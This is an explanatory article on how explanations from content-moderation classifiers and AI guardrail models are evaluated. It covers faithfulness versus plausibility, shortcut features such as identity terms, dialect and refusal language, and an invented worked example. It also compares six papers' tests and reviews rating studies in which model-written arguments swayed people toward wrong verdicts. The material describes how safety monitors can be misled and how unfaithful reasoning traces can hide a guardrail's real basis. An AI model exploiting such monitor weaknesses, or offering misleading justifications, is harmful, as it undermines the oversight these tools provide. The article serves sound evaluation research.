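# Evaluating the explanations of safety and moderation classifiers: human ratings, reference rationales and causal tests

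## Convincing explanations and true ones: the distinction and a worked example

A moderation classifier is a program that takes text, such as a comment or forum post, and returns a label or a score for how likely the text is to break a set of rules. Platforms use them because people cannot check everything that users post. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) describes the usual arrangement for commercial services. The platform sends the text, and the service returns confidence scores for categories such as hate speech. The platform sets the threshold and decides whether to delete text that scores above it, put it behind an age barrier, hold it temporarily or send it to a human moderator. One of these services, Perspective API from the Alphabet subsidiary Jigsaw, handled 500 million requests a day in 2021.

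A guardrail model does the same job for AI systems, labelling users' prompts or the system's replies as safe or unsafe. The two kinds of program are becoming more alike. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) describes platforms turning to large language models as Perspective API goes out of service. These models have to interpret a moderation policy supplied as written instructions.

Many safety and moderation classifiers give no reasons for their verdicts. Meta's Llama Guard 3 returns a safety flag and a hazard category, and Google's ShieldGemma returns a probability. An explanation here means anything a system presents as the reason for its verdict, usually highlighted words, a written justification or a reasoning trace.

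Highlighting is the oldest of these forms in moderation research. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) applied LIME, a technique that estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction, to several hate-speech models and marked the highest-scoring words. Some newer guardrails produce the highlights themselves. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) trains two classifiers together, one to judge the prompt and one to label the words that explain the verdict. A written justification is a sentence or paragraph that accompanies the label, and a general-purpose language model will write one on request. A reasoning trace is text that a model, such as the guardrail GuardReasoner, writes before its verdict and that its developers present as the reasoning that led to it. Some guardrails combine these forms. LR-GUARD, the guardrail in *Efficient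 Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), lists the unsafe phrases in an explanation field and reconstructs a reasoning trace only on demand.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. They concede that this process has no standard definition. For a classifier, a narrower definition of faithfulness is enough, in which an explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reports what determined the verdict.

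An explanation can be plausible without being faithful to how the classifier reached its decision, and vice versa. Jacovi and Goldberg's example of plausibility alone is a separate text generator that learns from explanations people have written and then justifies each of the classifier's decisions. It is trained to write sentences that resemble human reasons, but nothing in that training ties the sentences to what the classifier did. A word-labelling component like Islam and Surdeanu's calls for some of the same caution. It learns from synthetic explanations that language models helped to produce, and although joint training may bring the highlights closer to the verdict, it does not guarantee that the highlighted words affected the verdict.

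An explanation can also be true but unconvincing. Suppose a classifier flags a post because of the signature that a mobile app adds at the bottom, and its explanation highlights the signature. A moderator would find that explanation absurd, but it would be correct, and engineers could probably use it to fix the classifier.

Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation shows how the model reached it. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) cites work on recidivism, college admission and credit in which unfaithful explanations could hide a model's reliance on race or gender from its users. In moderation, the person misled might be a reviewer who handles an appeal, sees that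 the explanation highlights an insult, and upholds the removal.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge faithfulness, because "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". Comparing an explanation with reasons that people marked in advance has a related problem, since those reasons reflect what the model should have relied on, which may differ from what it did rely on. Usefulness is also a poor guide to faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and would make better decisions with the system than without it, even though it picked the highlights at random.

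The HateXplain results show that the quality of a model's highlights can differ from the accuracy of its labels. For one hateful post, several models gave the correct label but highlighted different words, while the language model BERT highlighted several of the words that human annotators had chosen but gave the wrong label. Across the dataset, models that classified very well did not score high on the measures of plausibility or faithfulness.

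Written justifications can also be disconnected from the decisions they are meant to explain. Chance and Chang gave models 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs, and asked whether the writer was using the slur in a reclaimed or a derogatory sense. They tested the models once with a bare task description and once with explicit definitions of the two senses. The definitions changed the models' justifications more than their decisions. Some of this difference may come from models repeating words in the prompt, because Chance and Chang analysed the vocabulary of the justifications. Still, when a model's stated reason changes but its decision doesn't, there is cause to doubt that the reason describes what produced the decision.

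Faithfulness is a matter of degree, because an explanation is nearly always simpler than the computation it describes and so leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather researchers ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. They also warn against exempting systems whose makers call them interpretable by design, and a reasoning trace needs the same checking as any other explanation.

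### Spurious features in moderation

An unfaithful explanation does the most damage when it hides a bad basis for the verdict, and moderation classifiers have often relied on bad ones. One kind is a spurious feature, or shortcut, which predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with whether the content breaks the rules. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces such features to two origins, using the example of a classifier that tells waterbirds from landbirds. Some correlations exist in the world, where waterbirds appear in front of water more often than landbirds do. Others come from how people collect the data. If only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature, the signature predicts "waterbird" in that dataset but not elsewhere.

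The best-known case in moderation involves identity terms. Abusive comments often name the group they attack, so a classifier can learn to treat the name as a sign of abuse. Dixon and colleagues demonstrated this in 2018 and proposed measuring it with synthetic test sentences, as the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts. The problem persisted in later systems. Hartmann and colleagues sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024. They found that the services frequently relied on group terms such as "black" to predict hate speech, and missed a good deal of hate speech that avoided such terms.

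Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, found the same behavior in BERT and its relative RoBERTa after training both on CivilComments, a large set of online comments with toxicity labels. They identified ten surface patterns associated with a label, six of which contained identity words. When they had a language model edit the patterns out of comments while preserving the meaning, the predictions shifted for all ten. Because patterns that occurred together were removed together, the measured shift is an upper limit on what any one of them contributes, though nine of the ten passed a stricter test on BERT in which they were removed one at a time. One of the ten was also derogatory language, which is relevant to toxicity. Still, the practical effect is clear in BERT's accuracy, which was 92.6% overall but only 59.0% for the combination of identity group and label on which it did worst.

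Dialect is the other long-standing case, and the same 2026 review summarises two studies of it from 2019. Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets. Sap's group also found that annotators who knew a tweet's likely dialect were less inclined to call it offensive, which suggests that the labels are partly at fault. This makes the problem hard to catch with an ordinary accuracy test, because test labels from the same annotators contain the same error.

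Recent audits still find the effect, but its direction now varies by filter and dialect. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) measured an average toxicity score 1.8 times as high for African American English as for standard English in toxic-bert, a widely used open model. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested filters that screen prompts for image generators, using the same prompts in standard English and five other dialects. One open-source filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. Its error rate was about the same for Indian English as for standard English, and lower for Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation service, by contrast, caught slightly fewer harmful prompts in African American and Jamaican English than in standard English.

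Any unusual spelling might affect a filter, so Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard prompts until a text-embedding model placed them as far from the originals as the dialect versions. Gaps of up to 28 percentage points remained after they subtracted the effect of the typos. GPT-5.4 wrote the dialect versions, so the size of the effect on prompts that dialect speakers type themselves is less certain.

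A moderation classifier can also learn artefacts of data collection, similar to the photographer's signature. Hartmann and colleagues cite an early dataset by Waseem and Hovy in which one author had written 90% of the racist tweets. A classifier could do well on that data by learning that person's habits.

Guardrail models have newer forms of the same problem, because their makers often generate the training data with other models. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, noticed that safe prompts in the training set of the guardrail WildGuard tend to be questions, while harmful ones tend to be commands. The question mark and words like "What" and "How" were most strongly associated with "safe". When they gave WildGuard and another guardrail meaningless lists of words, the models generally rejected more of the lists as they included more words from the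 harmful training prompts.

In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found a starker imbalance in WildGuardMix, a dataset that includes replies to harmful prompts. All 10,651 refusals among those replies are labelled "unharmful". That label is reasonable for a real refusal, but a reply can contain both refusal language and harmful content. Guardrails trained on this dataset or a similar one had learned to treat refusal language as a sign of safety. GuardReasoner was among them, even though it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The effect was much weaker in two guardrails built on a dataset with more varied safe replies.

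### Four invented classifiers with one explanation

Researchers evaluate explanations in three main ways. They ask people to rate how convincing an explanation is. They measure how much its words overlap with a reference rationale, which is the set of words that annotators, or a language model standing in for them, marked as the reason for the label. Or they delete the cited words, keep only those words, change a suspected feature or alter the written reasoning, and see how this affects the verdict. If Jacovi and Goldberg are right, ratings and reference rationales measure plausibility, and only these interventions might measure faithfulness.

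An example in which the truth is known helps to check this. The post and the classifiers here are invented, and they serve as the test case from here on. Suppose a forum's staff collected most of their toxic training examples from the mobile app, which ends every post with the same signature. The signature then predicts "toxic" in the training data although it breaks no rule. Now this post arrives:

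> You idiots ruined this thread. Sent via ForumApp

T is 1 if a post contains an insult and 0 otherwise, and F is 1 if the post ends "Sent via ForumApp" and 0 otherwise. For this post, both are 1. Each classifier combines T and F into the log-odds of "toxic". If p is the probability that the post is toxic, the odds are p/(1 − p) and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of one half, positive values mean that "toxic" is the more likely label, and each additional unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Log-odds of z correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

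| Classifier | Log-odds of "toxic" | Value for this post | Does it use the signature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult only | −3 + 6T | −3 + 6 = 3 | No |
| Mostly signature | −3 + 5F + T | −3 + 5 + 1 = 3 | Yes, with five times the weight of the insult |
| Either | −3 + 6 max(F, T) | −3 + 6 = 3 | Yes, as an alternative to the insult |
| Both | −3 + 6FT | −3 + 6 = 3 | Yes, but only together with an insult |

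The expression max(F, T) is the larger of the two values, so it equals 1 when at least one feature is present. The product FT equals 1 only when both are present.

All four classifiers output log-odds of 3, which is odds of about 20 to 1 and a probability of 0.953. All four also highlight the word "idiots" as their explanation. A moderator would see the same verdict, score and highlight each time, and would probably find the highlight convincing.

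Whether the highlight is faithful depends on the classifier's formula. Under Insult only, it is faithful because "idiots" alone determines the verdict. Under Mostly signature, it shows the minor contribution and omits the major one. Under Both, it shows one of the two conditions that the classifier requires. The Either formula is a harder case. The insult is enough for a "toxic" verdict, so the highlight is true as far as it goes, but the signature is also enough, and the moderator has no way of knowing that.

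Discussions of cases like these often merge two questions: whether the classifier uses a spurious feature, and whether its explanation discloses that use. The audits of identity terms and dialect mostly answer the first, and would be just as informative about systems that gave no explanations. A correlation in the training data does not establish that a classifier uses the feature. In a dataset on whether one sentence follows from another, Ravuru and Srivastava found a word pattern that raised the odds of one label tenfold, but neither BERT nor RoBERTa depended on it.

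The second question can't be answered from the explanation alone. The highlights for Insult only and Mostly signature both omit the signature, but this is a fault only for Mostly signature. The remedies also differ. If the highlights for Mostly signature included "Sent via ForumApp", the forum's staff would still have to retrain the classifier, but they could keep the explanation method.

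## What published moderation and guardrail papers measure

To judge whether a system's explanations disclose what drove its verdicts, a reader has to find the number behind the paper's claim of good explanations. That number is evidence of faithfulness only if it would have been different had the classifier relied on a shortcut and still given the same explanations. A number that would have stayed the same may still be useful for other reasons.

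Islam and Surdeanu make two such claims about LEG, their word-highlighting guardrail. One is that LEG explains its verdicts at least as well as earlier systems do. They support this with a score for how much LEG's highlighted words overlap with reference rationales from the language model GPT-4o-mini. The four invented forum classifiers would all get the same overlap score because they all highlight "idiots", even though one of them bases its verdicts mostly on the signature.

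To support the other claim, that LEG's explanations are faithful, Islam and Surdeanu masked the words LEG had highlighted most confidently and found that it then classified prompts less accurately. Accuracy might not have fallen if LEG had relied mainly on other words. For example, removing "idiots" from the forum post lowers the probability of "toxic" from 0.953 to 0.047 under Insult only, but just to 0.881 under Mostly signature. The masking result is therefore evidence about faithfulness, unlike the overlap score.

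### Six papers compared

The table below covers six papers that either present explanations or written reasoning as a strength of a moderation system or propose a way to score them. Each paper also reports some measurement that bears on the quality of the explanations or reasoning. HateXplain, from 2020, is included because later hate-speech papers reuse its data and respond to its measures. The other five are from 2026. The set is neither exhaustive nor a random sample, and it includes no papers from between 2020 and 2026, so it can't show how practice changed. It illustrates the kinds of evidence to expect, but not how common each kind is across the field.

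*HateXScore* (Hu and Lee, 2026) proposes a score for the explanations that language models write about hate speech. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents ARBITER, a guardrail that writes the best case for calling a prompt safe and the best case for calling it unsafe, compares them, and outputs a label with the phrases that justify it. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail trained to write a rationale based on a safety policy and then a verdict that follows from the rationale. *AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that checks text against policies supplied by its operator. For each policy, the guardrail chooses whether to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

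Four of the columns need exact definitions:

- **Human rating:** people assess the explanations that the evaluated system itself produced.
- **Deletion or retention:** a deletion test removes the cited words and measures how far the predicted probability falls, and a retention test keeps only the cited words.
- **Counterfactual edit:** the authors change one feature of the input, such as the forum signature, and check both the verdict and what the explanation says about it.
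- **Planted shortcut:** the authors put a spurious feature into the training data on purpose, so that they know what the classifier relies on.

| Paper | Form of explanation | Human rating | Overlap | Deletion or retention | Counterfactual edit | Intervention on the reasoning | Planted shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathew and colleagues (HateXplain) | Highlighted words | No | Yes, with human rationales | Both | No | Not applicable | No |
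| Hu and Lee (HateXScore) | Written justification with quotations | Yes | No | Deletion | No | No | No |
| Islam and Surdeanu (LEG) | Highlighted words | No | Yes, with a language model's labels | Deletion | No | Not applicable | No |
| Islam and colleagues (ARBITER) | Reasoning trace and cited phrases | Yes, of the trace | Yes, for the phrases | Deletion, for the phrases | No | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues (ConsisGuard) | Reasoning trace | No | No | No | No | No | No |
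| Kazemi Rad and colleagues (AdaGuard) | Reasoning trace | No | No | No | No | Partly | No |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. LEG counts as having a deletion test, although it reports the fall in classification performance rather than in probability. ConsisGuard gets a "no" for intervention even though Wang and colleagues intervene inside the model with causal tracing, a technique for locating the internal components that carry a particular behavior. They use it to choose a target for training, not to test whether the written rationale accounts for the verdict.

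The "partly" for AdaGuard was the hardest entry to decide. During training, whenever the model had reasoned about a policy, Kazemi Rad and colleagues also sampled a verdict from it without reasoning. They rewarded the reasoning if only the verdict with reasoning was right, and penalised it if only the verdict without reasoning was right. This does test how removing the reasoning affects the verdict, but all of the reasoning is removed at once, so the comparison can't show whether the particular reasons given made the difference. The two verdicts can also differ by chance because they are sampled independently.

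### Tallies and patterns

Four of the six papers report a deletion test, and three report an overlap score. Two have people assess the system's own explanations. Only HateXplain includes a retention test, and only AdaGuard intervenes on the reasoning, in the limited way just described. None of the six changes a suspected feature and then checks whether the explanation accounts for it, and none plants a shortcut.

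The choice of test seems to depend on the form of the explanation. All four papers in which the system highlights or quotes words from the input include a deletion test. Reasoning traces are mostly judged by a person or a language model instead. For ARBITER, which produces both forms, Islam and colleagues delete the cited phrases and rerun the guardrail, but they have two annotators read the traces. Convenience is probably part of the reason, since it's obvious how to remove a quoted phrase from a prompt and much less obvious what to remove to test an argument. As a result, the longest explanations look most like an account of how the system decided but have the least evidence that they are one.

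"Human evaluation" in a paper's table of contents can also mean several things. In the LEG paper, a single expert marked unsafe words in 150 prompts, and Islam and Surdeanu used those marks to check GPT-4o-mini's reference labels, not LEG's highlights. In the AdaGuard paper, an annotator rescored 82 traces by Gemma-4-31B, the model that generated the training data. These are reasonable checks on data quality, but they don't assess the guardrails' own explanations, so both papers have a "no" in that column.

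When people assessed the system's own output, they answered more specific questions than whether it was convincing. ARBITER's annotators checked whether each part of the trace served its purpose, whether its conclusion matched the guardrail's verdict, and whether that conclusion was correct. The three annotators in the HateXScore study judged whether the quoted text influenced the model's prediction, but they worked from the post, the prediction and the explanation, none of which shows what influenced the prediction. Hu and Lee report that their automatic score agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another, and treat this as support for the score. This agreement suggests that the score tracks what careful readers expect. But part of the score comes from masking the quoted words and measuring the effect, and where that result differs from the annotators'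 judgments of influence, the masking result is better evidence.

All four guardrail papers rely partly on a language model to write reference rationales or judge outputs. GPT-4o-mini wrote the reference rationales for LEG and ARBITER. A language model scores the consistency of ConsisGuard's rationales, and a different one, GPT-OSS-120B, rates the quality of AdaGuard's traces during training. GPT-4o-mini supplied both the training and test labels for LEG, so a high overlap score mainly shows that the highlighter learned to mark the words GPT-4o-mini would mark.

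The deletion tests are the strongest evidence in the table, but they don't show whether the cited words are enough on their own to produce the classification. A retention test could help with this. Deleting "idiots" lowers the probability to 0.047 under Insult only and also under the invented classifier Both, which needs an insult and the signature together. Keeping "idiots" and dropping the signature would distinguish the two classifiers. The three 2026 papers with deletion tests also don't compare removing the cited words with removing the same number of other words, so it is hard to judge how large a fall in probability should count as large.

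### What the papers mean by "faithful"

Some of the confusion comes from the word "faithful". The LEG and ARBITER papers use it in roughly the sense that matters here, to mean that the verdict depends on the cited words, but their conclusions go further than their tests. If removing the cited words lowers the verdict's probability, those words mattered, but the drop gives little evidence about whether anything else did. When Islam and colleagues trained and tested ARBITER on WildGuardMix, the mean probability of "unsafe" was still 0.561 after they had deleted every cited phrase they could match in the prompt. That average doesn't show whether the remaining text was harmful in its own right or the guardrail was responding to something it hadn't cited.

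One of Hu and Lee's measures, "quotation faithfulness", is based on how much the predicted probability changes when the words quoted in the explanation are masked. The score is the size of that change if the model labels the post hateful, and one minus the change if it labels the post non-hateful. A change of 0.05 therefore scores 0.05 for a "hateful" verdict and 0.95 for a "non-hateful" one. The intuition is that a harmless post shouldn't contain any words that swing the verdict. But under the second rule, an explanation scores high by quoting words that made no difference, which is close to the opposite of what "faithfulness" usually means.

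The overall HateXScore averages quotation faithfulness with three other measures, which check whether the explanation states a conclusion, whether it names a protected group, and whether its parts are consistent with one another. For a "hateful" verdict, the consistency check requires a quotation faithfulness of only 0.3. An explanation that just reaches this level and passes everything else gets (1 + 0.3 + 1 + 1)/4, or 0.825 out of 1. Anyone using the score to look for shortcuts should therefore read quotation faithfulness separately, and only for "hateful" verdicts. This is possible because Hu and Lee report the four components alongside the average.

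In the ConsisGuard paper, Wang and colleagues call a guardrail faithful when its rationale applies the policy correctly and its verdict follows from the rationale. They state that this definition addresses a different question from the usual one about chain-of-thought reasoning. They are worried about guardrails that identify a harmful request in their reasoning and then label it safe, or that find nothing wrong and block it anyway. Consistency is a sensible thing to want from a guardrail, and a rationale that points to "safe" is clearly a poor account of an "unsafe" verdict. But agreement between the two is only weak evidence that the rationale is a good account. If each of the four forum classifiers wrote "this post insults other users, which the rules forbid" and then answered "toxic", all four would look consistent, however each had reached its verdict.

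The scoring instructions make the score an even worse measure of whether a rationale is true. The evaluating model is told to deduct three points out of ten when a harmful verdict rests on a single neutral word, and to expect explicit evidence of harm behind any harmful verdict. Suppose Mostly signature honestly wrote that the post is probably toxic because it ends "Sent via ForumApp". That rationale would lose points, while a false one about the insult would keep them. The deduction is still fair as a check on whether the guardrail applies its policy properly.

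Work on guardrails that take their rules from the operator uses "faithful" in a fourth sense. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) write of "faithfully" judging complex policies, meaning applying the rules with care. They also run an experiment that does test causal dependence, which they call a probe of policy grounding. Searching papers for the word "faithful" would therefore find some measurements that aren't causal and miss some that are. It's safer to replace the word with a description of the test, such as "the probability fell when they removed the cited phrases", and check how much of the original claim that result supports.

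### The claim that guardrails lack faithfulness analyses

Claims about what earlier papers failed to measure need checking too. Hu and Lee cite HateXplain for its overlap measures and say that masking tests are rarely adapted to hate speech, but HateXplain reported both deletion and retention results in 2020. They themselves mention a 2022 study by Balkir and colleagues that measured how necessary and how sufficient individual words were for a hate-speech verdict. Hu and Lee also write that HARE, a 2023 system that reasons about hate speech step by step, doesn't cross-check explanations against target groups or measure overall consistency. Those are components of their own score, and neither involves a causal test, so the comparison doesn't show whether HARE's reasoning was faithful.

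In the LEG paper, Islam and Surdeanu write that no existing guardrail offers a faithful and actionable explanation, and that the few attempts at explainable guardrails have no faithfulness evaluation. They name GuardReasoner; ShieldLM, which justifies its verdicts in ordinary language based on human-written rules; and R²-Guard, which combines safety categories in a probabilistic model. The ARBITER paper, which shares two authors with the LEG paper, makes the more cautious claim that reasoning guardrails generally don't provide faithfulness analyses. It also discusses ThinkGuard, which learns from written critiques.

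An explanation that nobody has tested may still be accurate, so the strong version of the claim is wrong to equate "untested" with "unfaithful." Islam and Surdeanu also object that explanations from GuardReasoner and ShieldLM aren't guaranteed to be faithful, but masking up to three words doesn't guarantee that LEG's are either.

The weak version of the claim has more support. For GuardReasoner, ShieldLM and ThinkGuard, the evidence is how later papers describe them, though those papers don't all come from one group. Wang and colleagues, none of whom worked on the LEG or ARBITER papers, also write that most work on reasoning guardrails evaluates them mainly by the accuracy of the final decision. The three reasoning guardrails in the table also fit the pattern. ConsisGuard measures consistency, and AdaGuard measures whether having a trace improves the verdict. AdaGuard is a partial exception,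 because its comparison at least shows how verdicts with and without reasoning differ.

ARBITER is the third, and its own traces are open to the same complaint. The deletion test covers only the phrases they cite. There is some reason to test more than those phrases, because annotators found that the deliberation, the part of the trace that compares the two cases, agreed with the final label in only about 85% of 200 examples. Deliberations are limited to 40 tokens (words or parts of words), so some may have stopped before reaching a conclusion. In the remaining mismatches, it's hard to see how the label could have followed from the deliberation.

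Other researchers have run causal tests on guardrails they didn't build. Li and colleagues gave models a list of rules and a conversation that broke one of them, then deleted only the broken rule, so that the correct verdict became "safe". The general-purpose model Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which was trained specifically for this kind of task, did so in only 36%. The researchers also reordered the rules, which shouldn't affect the verdict, and found that GuardReasoner-3B was only about 66% consistent across the orderings. That figure needs some caution because GuardReasoner learned a fixed notion of harm and wasn't designed for rules that change with each operator.

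These experiments, like Feng and colleagues' finding that GuardReasoner treats refusal language as a sign of safety, show what the verdict depends on, but not whether the written reasoning mentions it. For a guardrail that writes a trace, the rule-deletion experiment could test both with little extra work if the evaluator kept the trace from each run and checked which rule it cites. If the guardrail still returns "unsafe" after the broken rule is deleted, and its trace now cites a different rule that the conversation doesn't break, there is good reason to doubt that either trace gave the real basis for the verdict.

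## Asking people to rate explanations

People assessed the system's own explanations in only two of the six papers compared above, and such studies are rare across explainable AI. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, cites an estimate that fewer than 1% of papers in the field test their explanations with people. Raters can judge only what the researchers show them, which usually doesn't include how the classifier reached its verdict, so these studies are not a gold standard, even though explanations are for people to read.

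### How a rating study works

Researchers pick a set of posts, collect a verdict and an explanation for each, and ask several people to score every explanation. Studies differ in whom they ask. *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (Wang, Hee and colleagues, 2023) recruited 2,400 US residents through two crowdsourcing sites. *Is Explanation All You Need?* (Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 15 AI researchers. *RAGing Against Misogyny* (Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues, 2026) used two of its own authors, both experts in misogynistic language, to score explanations of posts whose misogyny is implied. Experts are more likely to notice when an explanation misreads a coded phrase. But authors have a stake in the result, so the two scored the explanations in random order without knowing which system had written each one.

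Raters normally see the post and the explanation, with the verdict either stated or obvious from the explanation. They may see one explanation at a time or several side by side. A side-by-side choice shows which explanation people prefer, but the preferred one may still be poor, so Crescenzi and colleagues let raters answer "None" when every explanation was wrong.

The wording of the question affects what the ratings measure. Wang, Hee and colleagues asked separately about fluency, informativeness, soundness and persuasiveness, and defined persuasiveness as whether the explanation "seems convincing". The 18 annotators in *Explain the Flag* (2026) scored how well an explanation "reflects why the text constitutes hate speech". That question is about the text, so its answer doesn't depend on which system flagged the text or why. The annotators also scored fluency separately and could tick complaints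 such as "Too vague" or "Incorrect Details". Separate questions are useful because a fluent explanation can be unconvincing. When GPT-3 argued that hateful tweets were harmless, Wang, Hee and colleagues' raters gave it 3.04 out of 5 for fluency but 2.33 for persuasiveness.

Most of these studies use a five-point scale with a midpoint of 3, so an average of 3.4 is only mild approval. Crescenzi and colleagues used a three-point scale, from 0 for an unsupported explanation to 2 for one that identifies the misogynistic assumption and has clear support.

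Finally, researchers report how far the raters agree. For two raters the usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer. Suppose two raters each call 70% of explanations convincing and give the same answer on 80% of all the explanations. By chance they would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.22/0.42, or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

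Crescenzi and colleagues' two raters reached agreement of 0.505 for Italian and 0.454 for English when they scored the explanations for support, but only 0.286 and 0.333 when they chose a favourite. After they discussed their disagreements and rescored those cases separately, agreement rose to 0.925 and 0.702. The figures from before the discussion are more useful to a reader, because the later ones partly measure its effect. Di Bonaventura and colleagues' 15 researchers reached 0.38 on Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic for larger groups. When agreement is that low, the average score hides real differences of opinion. High agreement would show that the raters apply the same standard, but not that it is the right one for judging a classifier.

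### Why ratings can't depend on the classifier's internals

A rater who sees only the post, the verdict and the explanation can base a score only on those and on their own knowledge and taste. If two classifiers return the same verdict and explanation for a post, they must therefore receive the same expected rating, however different their formulas are. Using expert raters or asking a better question doesn't change this, and recruiting more raters only makes the estimate of that rating more precise.

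The four forum classifiers are such a case. Someone who rates the highlight "idiots" 5 out of 5 when it comes from the Insult only classifier has no reason to rate it lower when it comes from the Mostly signature classifier. If a separate group of people rated each classifier, the four averages would differ only by chance.

A wider sample of posts would separate some of the classifiers, though for a different reason. Consider this harmless post:

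> Thanks, that fixed it. Sent via ForumApp

Here F = 1 and T = 0. The Insult only and Both classifiers give log-odds of −3 and let the post through. Mostly signature gives 2 and Either gives 3, so they classify it as toxic with probabilities of 0.881 and 0.953. Raters would object to almost any explanation of those verdicts, but they'd be reacting to an obvious mistake that an accuracy test would also catch. The Both classifier misses insults from outside the app. If the study includes only posts that the classifier flagged, which is a common-sense way to sample explanations of toxicity, raters never see those misses.

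A faithful explanation can even get low ratings. If Mostly signature highlighted "Sent via ForumApp", raters would probably score it near the bottom of the scale, and a team that chose its explanation method by rating would discard the one that had revealed the fault. *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning* (Aziz, 2026), a master's thesis, raises a similar concern about language models. Developers train them to produce answers that people prefer, which can favor fluent explanations that don't represent the underlying computation.

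The forum example holds the explanation fixed and varies the classifier. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) did the reverse in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*. Their model used only race and gender, predicting that Black men would fail the bar exam and that everyone else would pass. The researchers showed 83 people the same eight predictions with different amounts of accompanying material. The material was accurate but didn't help people judge how the model decided. The fullest version included accuracy figures, charts of the candidate's grades and profiles of similar candidates.

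People who saw the fullest version agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, against 69.5% for the others. Their mean satisfaction with the explanation was 34.2 on the researchers' questionnaire, against 26.4. Nobody in any group worked out the rule completely. The people who saw the least material were the most likely to notice a problem with race or gender, but only 12 of those 28 did. The task was about exam candidates, and moderators might be warier about hate speech. Still, the results show that satisfaction can rise a good deal without any improvement in the model.

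### Persuasion towards wrong verdicts

If ratings reflect the explanation's text and not the classifier, a good argument should also be able to convince people of a wrong verdict. Wang, Hee and colleagues tested this with 100 tweets from the HateXplain dataset, 25 each that none, one, two or all three of the dataset's annotators had called hateful. They told GPT-3 to explain why each tweet was hateful and, separately, why it was not. Because GPT-3 was given the label to justify, it made no classification decision that its explanation could faithfully describe.

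Different people rated the tweets' hatefulness from 1 to 5 with no explanation, with one of the two arguments, or with both side by side. These are the average ratings for the plain prompt, which asked for an explanation without step-by-step reasoning:

| Dataset label | No explanation | Argument for "hateful" | Argument for "not hateful" | Both arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not hateful | 3.16 | 3.64 | 2.73 | 3.14 |
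| Hateful | 3.96 | 3.94 | 3.57 | 3.97 |

The argument for "hateful" made harmless tweets seem worse, and the argument for "not hateful" made both kinds of tweet seem milder. All three shifts were statistically significant. The raters did find arguments for the wrong label less persuasive than arguments for the right one. They gave GPT-3's arguments for "hateful" 3.60 when the tweet was labelled hateful in the dataset and 3.37 when it wasn't. But the difference is small, and a moderator probably couldn't use it to spot a wrong verdict.

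Wang, Hee and colleagues also report that the explanations led people to misclassify about 20% of the tweets, but this figure is less reliable than the averages. They counted a tweet as misclassified if the majority verdict of three raters who saw an explanation differed from that of three other people who saw none. Half the tweets had already divided the dataset's annotators, so some majority verdicts would have changed with new raters even without explanations. The researchers could have estimated how many by having a second group rate the tweets without explanations.

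Showing both arguments barely changed the averages, though with the plain prompt many individual tweets still got a different verdict. Longer, step-by-step versions of the two arguments did better, but they averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 evaluators didn't scroll far enough to read them. The error count fell further when the researchers excluded those people.

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, found a larger benefit from presenting more than one side. They built a mock social network on which 450 people in Germany reported illegal posts, a right that the EU's Digital Services Act gives users. Participants chose which provision of German law each post broke. One group worked without AI advice, one saw a single provision suggested by the AI with a short rationale, and one saw the AI's arguments for and against several provisions.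 When the AI's advice was wrong, 46% of those who saw a single rationale chose correctly, compared with 74% of those who saw arguments for and against.

The single-rationale interface also highlighted the wrong provision in advance, so the rationale may account for only part of the gap. When the advice was correct, the median participant took 236 seconds with the other format, compared with 204 with the single rationale. Accuracy was also lower, at 82.0% compared with 86.7%, but that difference is small enough to be chance. Neither format improved the reasons that participants wrote in their own reports.

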